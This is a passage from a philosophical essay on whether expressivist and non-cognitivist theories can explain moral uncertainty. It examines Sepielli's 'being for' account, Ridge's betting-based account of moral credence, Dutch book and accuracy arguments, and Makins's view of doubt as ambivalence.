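Philosophers call considerations like the demon's threat "reasons of the wrong kind", and have not agreed on a general way to separate them from the right kind. Expressivists could try to exclude them by counting only people who are for blaming murder because they think it *deserves* blame. But thinking that something deserves blame is itself a normative judgement, which expressivists would have to explain by another attitude.

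A referee asked Bykvist and Olson whether cognitivists are any better off. They answer that cognitivists don't face this problem, because they don't explain certitude in terms of being for some other attitude. If the demon raised your credence that circumcision is right, you really would be more certain that it was right, however bad your reasons.

### Comparing moral and non-moral confidence

Sepielli also faces Ridge's problem of cross-attitudinal comparison, because degrees of belief and degrees of being for have no obvious common measure, even if both run from 0 to 1.

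Schroeder's book contains a possible way out, which is to treat belief as a kind of being for. Someone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 is for proceeding as if that were so. The comparison is then between two degrees of the same attitude. Bykvist and Olson find three costs in this proposal:

- The problems about degrees, listlessness and reasons of the wrong kind now affect ordinary beliefs as well. For example, a listless person might become less sure that 2 + 2 = 4.
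- Expressivists started from the idea that beliefs and desire-like attitudes are very different states. If all beliefs are cases of being for, they lose this motivation, and it is unclear why anyone should call ordinary beliefs cognitive.
- As Schroeder himself argues, the resulting theory cannot give the meaning of sentences about what is possible or about past and future.

Sepielli can't easily avoid these problems by adopting only Schroeder's account of negation. People combine moral and non-moral claims in sentences like "Either the shops are shut or lying is wrong", and Schroeder's account of logic works only if both halves express the same attitude, so he needs to reduce both kinds of belief to being for. *Against Being For* (2022) argues that Schroeder's theory of belief fails, but also mentions other general theories of belief that expressivists might use, including a functionalist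 one by Köhler. One of these might make moral and non-moral confidence comparable without reducing either to being for.

Beddor's account of plans as beliefs makes the comparison easy in the opposite way, by treating moral certitude as ordinary credence. Beddor still counts this as expressivism, because the credence is about the blame Ava will feel and not about any moral fact. But the view then resembles Lenman's and faces much the same objection, that Ava can be certain how she will react to meat eaters and still doubt whether her reaction is right.

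### More for a tautology than for happiness

Sepielli models his solution to the normalization problem on a rule of probability. The probability that some event or other will happen is 1, and no particular event can be more probable than that. Similarly, he sets the degree to which a person is for standing in some relation or other to an act at 1. In particular, everyone must be fully for *either blaming or not blaming* for the act.

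Suppose you are 80% sure that breaking promises is wrong. Then you are to degree 0.8 for blaming people who break promises, to degree 0.2 for not blaming them, and to degree 1 for either blaming or not blaming them. This gives "being for" a natural maximum and makes certitude in a claim and certitude in its negation add up to 1, which they did not when we multiplied Ridge's two factors.

A referee suggested a simpler definition of the maximum, on which a person is for something to degree 1 if there is nothing they are more for. Bykvist and Olson point out that anyone who found utilitarianism more likely than every other moral theory would then be fully certain of it. For example, someone who gave it a 40% chance and two rivals 30% each would count as certain of it.

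Sepielli's rule avoids this, but it requires everyone to be for a tautology, which is true whatever happens. Being for is supposed to motivate action, and Bykvist and Olson doubt that anyone can be motivated to blame or not blame, since everyone does one or the other whatever they decide. Goldstein answers this doubt in the case of intentions. A person who intends to go to the store or not go will fulfil that intention whatever happens, can use any means, and has no reason to reconsider. We never mention such intentions because everyone has them. This makes sense of being for a tautology to the maximum degree, though it counts as motivation only in a minimal sense.

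Bykvist and Olson have a stronger objection. If you are for blaming to degree 0.8 but for blaming *or* not blaming to degree 1, you seem to prefer blaming or not blaming to blaming. They compare this to someone who is for being happy but slightly more for being free. Since this person is less than fully for being happy, Sepielli's rule implies that they are more for being happy or not happy than for being happy, which sounds absurd.

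Bykvist and Olson support this verdict with a principle of preference logic called disjunction interpolation. Under this principle, if you like a claim X at least as much as its negation, then "X or not-X" must rank no higher than X and no lower than not-X. In the example, X is at 0.8 and not-X is at 0.2, but "X or not-X" is at 1, above both.

Bykvist and Olson call the principle famous and compelling. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives a more general version in a list of principles "some of which are controversial", and its entry *Preference Logic* (2025) says that many proposed principles remain unsettled. But there is a good reason to accept the version that Bykvist and Olson use, which comes from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. In his theory, the desirability of a claim is an average of the desirabilities of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.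 So for a claim X and its negation:

desirability of (X or not-X) = P(X) × desirability of X + P(not-X) × desirability of not-X

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it. The table uses the same numbers for both measures and gives blaming and not blaming equal probability.

| | Degree of being for (Sepielli) | Desirability (Jeffrey) |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Not blaming | 0.2 | 0.2 |
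| Blaming or not blaming | 1 (the sum) | 0.5 (the average) |

If the chance of blaming were 0.9, the desirability of the tautology would rise to 0.74, but it could never exceed 0.8. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains, Jeffrey proposed setting the desirability of every tautology at zero. The scores in the table would then fall by 0.5, to 0.3 for blaming and −0.3 for not blaming. Tautologies are at the top of the probability scale but in the middle of the desirability scale, so no single measure can behave like both.

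### Is being for a preference?

Sepielli could deny that being more for one thing than another means preferring it. Bykvist and Olson reply that he would then need to name a difference between being for and preference that makes the result about tautologies acceptable. They don't see how he could, because Schroeder describes being for as a state that, other things being equal, motivates people to do what they are for.

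But intentions motivate people too, and degrees of intention don't work like degrees of preference. Suppose you are going out tonight, probably for Thai food but perhaps for Indian. You are more firmly committed to having Thai or Indian than to having Thai, and this commitment may lead you to book a babysitter. The stronger commitment isn't absurd, and it doesn't mean you prefer "Thai or Indian" to Thai. If being for is like intention, Sepielli can accept disjunction interpolation for preferences but deny that it applies to being for.

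Expressivists who follow Schroeder have a reason to say this anyway, because his solution to the negation problem requires "being for" to be more like intention than desire. The objection from preference logic therefore seems less serious than Bykvist and Olson suggest. The harder problem is that people's intentions to blame can change with their mood, caution or a demon's threats, while their moral certitude stays the same.

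### The argument in *Moral Uncertainty*

In chapter 7 of *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues restate these four objections, which concern degrees, listlessness, reasons of the wrong kind and comparisons. They also keep the analogy with happiness and the conclusion that the being-for account is "not promising". Olson did not co-write the book, but MacAskill and colleagues say in their acknowledgements that they based the chapter on Bykvist and Olson's two papers, from 2009 and 2012.

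In 2012, Bykvist and Olson questioned the idea of a tautologous act. In the chapter, however, they allow Sepielli to insist that being certain that an act is either wrong or not wrong just is being motivated to blame or not to blame, curious as that sounds. They instead argue that a preference for "blaming or not blaming" over "blaming" could never guide anyone's actions and would be absurd to have.

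The chapter moves disjunction interpolation and Schroeder's reduction of belief to being for into footnotes. A remark that the reduction has many drawbacks replaces the list of three. Another new footnote mentions Richard Holton's work on partial intentions and distinguishes these, which feed into a decision, from full intentions, which constitute one. According to Goldstein, Holton's partial intentions don't come in degrees, because Holton calls an intention partial when it is one of several incompatible plans for reaching the same end. The chapter doesn't discuss Goldstein's own theory. Its criticism that Sepielli gives no argument for degrees of being for is fair, but non-cognitivists had such an argument by 2020.

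MacAskill and colleagues begin the chapter by saying that it is surprisingly hard, "though perhaps not impossible", for a non-cognitivist to accommodate moral uncertainty. They conclude that a plausible non-cognitivist account faces considerable obstacles, but they do not claim to have shown that one is impossible.

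## Do later expressivist theories escape the objections?

Lenman, Sepielli and the others looked for some part of a moral judgement that could vary with certitude, such as a belief or a second attitude. In his 2018 paper, Ridge argues that this search was a mistake. Smith assumed that certitude must be a structural feature of the judgement, as strength is of a desire, and his respondents accepted this. Ridge rejects the assumption because the usual accounts of confidence in ordinary factual claims don't treat confidence as a structural feature.

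### Confidence as what a person would stake

Although philosophers disagree about what credences are, most accept betting odds as a good way to detect them. Ridge understands betting broadly, since some people don't care about money and others dislike gambling. A pedestrian who crosses the road when the traffic lights are red is betting that the drivers will stop. She risks her life for a little convenience, so she must be very confident that they will.

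What she would risk depends on her belief about the drivers, but also on what she wants, what else she believes and what she would choose in situations that never arise. Her willingness to bet is therefore a feature of her whole psychology. David Lewis and Donald Davidson went further and held that having a credence is just being someone whose best overall interpretation includes it.

Ridge's argument runs roughly as follows:

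1. A person's credence in a claim is, or at least shows itself in, what she would stake on its truth.
2. To find her credence, we consider the nearest possible situation in which she believes that something she cares about depends on whether the claim is true and on what she does. Then we see what she chooses.
3. For this to work with a moral claim, she must be able to have conditional beliefs like "If lying is wrong and I lie, I will suffer for it".
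4. Quasi-realists accept that people have moral beliefs in the ordinary sense of "belief", and they must explain conditional moral beliefs anyway to solve the Frege–Geach problem.
5. So quasi-realists can say the same about moral credence as realists do.

The argument succeeds only if quasi-realists can solve the Frege–Geach problem, because step 4 requires a solution. It doesn't help old-fashioned emotivists. If a moral judgement is just a feeling, the only obvious bet is that the feeling will last, and Ridge calls that proposal hopeless.

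On Ridge's hybrid theory, importance is separate from certitude because it is part of the content of the judgement. A thing's importance is how highly it ranks by the standards that a person's general moral outlook does not rule out.

This approach handles the objections to Ridge's abandoned 2007 formula much better. Suppose Mary would risk up to 9 units of what she cares about to gain 1 unit if lying is wrong. These odds correspond to a credence of 0.9. If depression halves how much she cares about everything, the bet becomes 4.5 units against 0.5, and the odds stay the same. Falling in love may change which prizes she wants, but it needn't change the odds she accepts. The scale has a natural maximum of 1 and applies to both lying and the weather, which gives Ridge the "common coin" that cross-attitudinal comparisons require.

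### How to bet on a moral claim

Most people would be puzzled if a bookmaker offered odds on utilitarianism, however sure they were that it was false. Ridge answers that people can have beliefs that connect moral claims with things they care about. Someone who believes in karma may think that if lying is wrong, liars tend not to get what they want, so for them telling a lie amounts to betting that lying isn't wrong.

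An atheist needs a different connection, and Ridge suggests a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this a *de dicto* desire, as distinct from a desire for some particular thing that one takes to be right, such as maximizing happiness. A bet that depended only on whether lying reduces happiness would measure confidence about the effects of lying, even if the bettor were a utilitarian.

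Ramsey's method, which starts from preferences between gambles, needs the same connection. Ridge imagines a choice between $500 for certain and a gamble that pays $1,000 if lying is wrong and $100 if it isn't. If every dollar is worth the same to Mary and she has no preference between the two, her credence *p* that lying is wrong satisfies 1000*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 500, so *p* is about 0.44. But she can have preferences about this gamble only if she can take seriously the idea that her payment depends on whether lying is wrong.

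According to Ridge, James Dreier suggested in a 2009 discussion on the philosophy blog PEA Soup that neither realists nor quasi-realists can really explain what it would be to "win" a bet on a fundamental moral claim. Danielsson had used much the same point as evidence for emotivism. Ridge agrees with Dreier that the two sides are in the same position but thinks both can do better, because Mary needs only to *believe* that the outcome depends on the moral truth, and nobody has to be able to pay her.

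It is less clear that expressivists can appeal to the *de dicto* desire. Shiller, in *The Problem of Other Attitudes*, points out that besides making moral judgements, people hope that they did the right thing, or wish that it were permissible to pay a kidnapper's ransom. Cognitivists can treat these as ordinary hopes and wishes with moral contents, but non-cognitivists must explain them without relying on such contents. They can't simply extend their explanation of moral judgement, because wishing that the ransom were permissible needn't motivate anyone to pay it. Beddor, in *A Solution to the Many Attitudes Problem*, includes the desire to do the right thing among the attitudes that non-cognitivists have neglected, and proposes a way to account for them all.

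Ridge is aware of the problem. He analyzes a desire to do the right thing as a combination of a person's general moral outlook, which is a desire-like state, and a desire to act as required by any standard that the outlook doesn't rule out.

This analysis does not easily account for the utilitarian philosopher who knows her own standard but still doubts it. If her outlook rules out every standard but the utilitarian one, then her desire to do the right thing is a desire to do what utilitarianism requires, and a bet that appeals to that desire won't reveal her doubt. If her outlook leaves other standards open, we need an explanation of how it can leave some more open than others. Ridge could say that the difference lies in how she would bet, but then it is hard to see what would guide her bets.

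### Pleasure or achievement

Smith also asked non-cognitivists to explain how certitude and importance affect what people do. Ridge tests his theory with an example in which Jones must choose between a pleasure and an achievement. Jones thinks that if both are good, they are equally good, but he has credence 0.9 that pleasure is good and only 0.7 that the achievement is. On a common-sense view, we would expect him to choose the pleasure.

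Expressivism alone doesn't predict this. Jones judges the two options equally good, so his judgements should motivate him equally towards each. Ridge therefore adds a *de dicto* desire to do what is best. The table shows how this desire breaks the tie, with probabilities calculated as if the two questions were independent.

| What is good | Best choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Either | 0.63 |
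| Only pleasure | Pleasure | 0.27 |
| Only the achievement | The achievement | 0.07 |
| Neither | Either | 0.03 |

Jones has a 7% chance of failing to do what is best if he chooses the pleasure and a 27% chance if he chooses the achievement. The gap of 20 percentage points doesn't depend on assuming independence, since it always equals the difference between 0.9 and 0.7.

Ridge's next example works less well. Jones compares a hedonistic life with the life of a struggling artist, which he thinks is very slightly better if achievement is good. His credence is 0.99 that pleasure is good and 0.55 that achievement is good. Ridge says that Jones will choose hedonism because choosing the artist's life carries a much greater risk of failing to do what is best.

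If achievement is good, the artist's life is best, whether or not pleasure is good too. The artist's life therefore has a 55% chance of being best, and hedonism has at most 45%, so a simple desire to do what is best would favour art instead.

Ridge can get the result he wants by giving Jones a desire that is sensitive to *how much* better one option is. Suppose a hedonistic life is worth 10 if pleasure is good, and an artist's life is worth 10.5 if achievement is good. Their expected values are then 9.9 and about 5.8. This repair seems reasonable, but it gives the *de dicto* desire a larger role, because that desire now responds to both certitude and importance. Ridge wanted the motivation that comes with the moral judgement itself to be primary.

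Smith has argued elsewhere that it is somewhat "fetishistic" to want to do what is right as such, instead of caring directly about honesty or other people. Ridge thinks his account makes this objection less serious, because a rational person needs the *de dicto* desire only to help with certain conflicts between goods. In *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, Sepielli (2016) argues that acting on moral uncertainty need not involve such motivation, and that the motivation is not bad. The second claim helps Ridge, but the first, if correct, suggests that people can respond sensibly to moral doubt without the desire he attributes to Jones.

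### Does everyone share the remaining problems?

Ridge admits that betting is an imperfect guide to credence. One difficulty is circularity. If Mary only half believes in karma, she will risk less on the claim that lying is wrong, no matter how sure she is of it. To correct for this, we need to know her credence in karma, but we must measure that through further bets, which depend on further credences.

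Bets can also change the credence they are supposed to measure. Ridge thinks it very unlikely that he will bang his head on the wall in the next minute, but he would think it more likely if he came to believe someone would pay him to. Similarly, an atheist who came to believe in punishment after death might become surer that lying is wrong.

Ridge replies that these problems affect confidence in factual claims too, so they give realists no advantage. That is true of realists who define credence by betting. But a cognitivist can treat bets as fallible evidence of an underlying degree of belief, which exists even when the bets fail to measure it. Bykvist and Olson treated bets this way when they compared betting to a thermometer.

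Ridge says that quasi-realists, like realists, can identify credence with whatever underlying state explains a person's betting dispositions. But quasi-realists think that for a moral claim this state is at bottom desire-like. We can then ask what changes in that state when someone becomes surer that lying is wrong. This is very close to Smith's original question. Ridge shows that quasi-realists can use the same test for credence as realists, but this leaves some doubt about whether they can explain why people pass it.

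Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson (2020), in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, reject Ridge's claim that expressivists and cognitivists are on a par. They argue that his account faces "severe difficulties" that do not arise for cognitivists.

Ridge himself identifies one way quasi-realists could be worse off. Some philosophers think that believing something outright is at most having a high enough credence in it. But quasi-realist theories describe outright judgements. For Gibbard, a moral judgement is a plan, and a plan settles what to do, much as an outright belief settles what to take for granted in reasoning. Ridge doubts that quasi-realists could coherently accept a view on which credences are more basic than outright beliefs.

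They could accept that people have both credences and outright beliefs, and that neither reduces to the other. Ridge notes that this view has drawbacks, since it seems to give people two systems for making decisions, which might disagree. And if there are no credences, Smith's challenge disappears. Whether Ridge's reply succeeds therefore depends partly on a dispute about credences and beliefs in general, not about morality.

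In *Noncognitivism, 'ought', and uncertainty*, Schwarz responds to Beddor's 2023 theory, on which, roughly, you believe that something ought to happen if it happens in the possibilities you like best among those you haven't ruled out. Schwarz objects that anyone who knows their own beliefs and preferences would then know what they think ought to happen, which leaves no room for moral doubt. His hunch is that we should start by describing people as having credences in moral claims, just as a realist would, and only then explain how that whole description can fit a world without moral facts. This would avoid building credences out of outright judgements, but Schwarz only sketches the idea, and an anti-realist would still have to provide the explanation in the second step.

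### Dutch books

Credences are supposed to obey the laws of probability. Ridge needs some reason to expect moral credences to do so, because a person whose odds were "all over the map" would have no definite credence on his account. He appeals to Dutch books, sets of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss.

Suppose Mary has credence 0.6 that lying is wrong and also 0.6 that it isn't. She will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if lying is wrong, and another 60p for one worth £1 if it isn't. She has spent £1.20, and exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20p whether or not lying is wrong. Ridge points out that this is a practical argument about avoiding losses. If it works at all, he says, it works whether or not her beliefs represent anything.

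However, the argument assumes that exactly one ticket pays. An expressivist must therefore first explain why "Lying is wrong" and "Lying is not wrong" can't both be correct, which is the negation problem again. Dreier's question about winning also matters here, because if nobody could ever settle the bets, Mary would lose £1.20, but someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would still lose £1, so losing would not show that someone's credences were incoherent. Ridge can reply that Mary need only believe that the bets will be settled, as a believer in karma does.

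Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, concludes that the standard arguments for obeying the laws of probability largely carry over from factual to moral credences. But Vallinder does not examine whether non-cognitivists can make sense of these arguments, so the conclusion holds only if cognitivism is true and can't support Ridge's claim that neither side has an advantage. Vallinder also finds arguments that derive credences from preferences less convincing in the moral case, because they imply that we can always compare amounts of value across moral theories. This casts some doubt on using Ramsey's method to measure moral credences.

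Julia Staffel takes up the missing question in a 2019 chapter, *Expressivism, Normative Uncertainty, and Arguments for Probabilism*. Makins groups Staffel with Sepielli, as someone who tries to explain moral doubt by building on "being for" rather than on beliefs. Expressivists of this kind need a reason why degrees of a desire-like attitude should obey the laws of probability. They can't simply borrow the realist's arguments about belief, which is what Ridge hopes to do.

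Another family of arguments, covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*, appeals to accuracy instead of money. Mary's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are further from the truth than 0.5 and 0.5 would be, whether or not lying is wrong. Her squared errors, a common measure of inaccuracy, add up to 0.52, compared with 0.50 for the alternative. Quasi-realists can call moral claims true, so they can state this argument. But they have to explain why it matters for a moral judgement to be close to the truth if its function is not to represent anything. Danielsson's emotivism ran into a similar difficulty.

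### Decisions with several moral objectives

In *Moral uncertainty, noncognitivism, and the multi‐objective story*, Robinson and Steele (2022) draw on an analogy between being unsure what matters morally and having several moral objectives at once. They argue that this analogy lets non-cognitivists keep our ordinary thought and talk about moral uncertainty while explaining how the underlying mental state could be non-cognitive.

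For example, suppose a lie that would spare a friend some pain scores 10 for welfare and −20 for honesty. Ann is 60% sure that only welfare matters and 40% sure that only honesty does. If she weights each score by her credence, the lie comes to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so she tells the truth. Ben has no doubts. He cares about both welfare and honesty, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so he does the same sum and also tells the truth.

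The most natural way to develop the analogy is to have an objective's weight correspond to credence and its score to importance. This meets Smith's challenge, since weights and scores can vary independently. Weights that add up to 1 also have a natural maximum, and falling in love needn't disturb the balance between welfare and honesty.

But the weights don't obviously help with cross-attitudinal comparisons, because caring about welfare with a weight of 0.6 is not like being 60% sure of rain. A demon could give you a motive to care more about honesty without making you any surer that it matters. Ann and Ben also seem to be in different states of mind. Ann thinks that one of two views is mistaken and would like to know which, while Ben thinks that both objectives matter and has nothing to find out. A non-cognitivist who uses the analogy must either find a further difference between them or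 argue that they differ only in how they talk.

### Doubt as ambivalence

Makins denies Smith's premise that desires vary only in strength and stability. People can want something and also want its opposite, and the degree of this conflict is a third feature. In Plato's *Republic*, Leontius sees some corpses and is torn between a desire to look and disgust. A single scale running from strong desire to strong aversion would place him in the middle, along with people who don't care either way. Psychologists began to distinguish these cases after 1972, when K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring positive and negative attitudes on separate scales.

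Makins calls a person ambivalent when they have motivating reasons for two options that exclude each other. Ambivalence increases with the strength of the reasons and with how evenly balanced they are. Makins explains high certitude as low ambivalence, and importance as the strength of the attitude.

Makins's main example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose during the Second World War between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Makins thinks "torn" describes the student better than "uncertain", which suits someone wondering about tomorrow's weather. The account also predicts that doubt weakens motivation, and Makins cites studies of diet, smoking and drug use in which people's attitudes predicted their behaviour less well when they were ambivalent.

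This answers Smith's argument without adding a belief or a second layer of attitudes. It also suggests a natural maximum for certitude, which a person would reach if they had no conflicting reasons.

Depression is still a problem, but it now has the opposite effect. Suppose the student's reasons for going and for staying both have strength 6, and depression reduces both to 3. They are still evenly balanced but weaker, so he is less ambivalent. This view therefore implies that he is surer about what he ought to do, which is no more plausible than the earlier result that depression makes people less sure.

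The problem with the strength of attitudes also arises for healthy people. Someone may have no idea whether killing snails is wrong and hardly care. Her conflicting attitudes are weak, so she is barely ambivalent, yet she is not at all certain. Conversely, a woman may be certain that she must report her brother to the police and still feel terribly torn about it. Makins accepts that a person can be ambivalent even when one set of reasons clearly outweighs the other, but this makes it harder to identify ambivalence with doubt.

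Makins anticipates the complaint that ambivalence is a relation between attitudes, whereas certitude belongs to a single judgement. Makins replies that ordinary uncertainty matters in practice only when it creates a conflict. If you would take an umbrella whether or not it rained, your doubts about the rain don't affect your decision. But you would still have those doubts. Similarly, a historian can be unsure whether it was wrong to assassinate Caesar, with no decision to make and no strong feelings on either side.

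Makins also says little about how moral confidence compares with non-moral confidence, or about the laws of probability. Makins argues that non-cognitivists can set aside the case of someone with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival theory, because hardly anyone except a few moral philosophers thinks like this. But people who never assign numbers to moral theories still say they are surer that torture is wrong than that it will rain tomorrow. MacAskill and colleagues assume that certitude obeys at least some of the laws of probability, and Makins doesn't show that ambivalence obeys any. Quasi-realists would need more than this, and Makins leaves their view for separate treatment.
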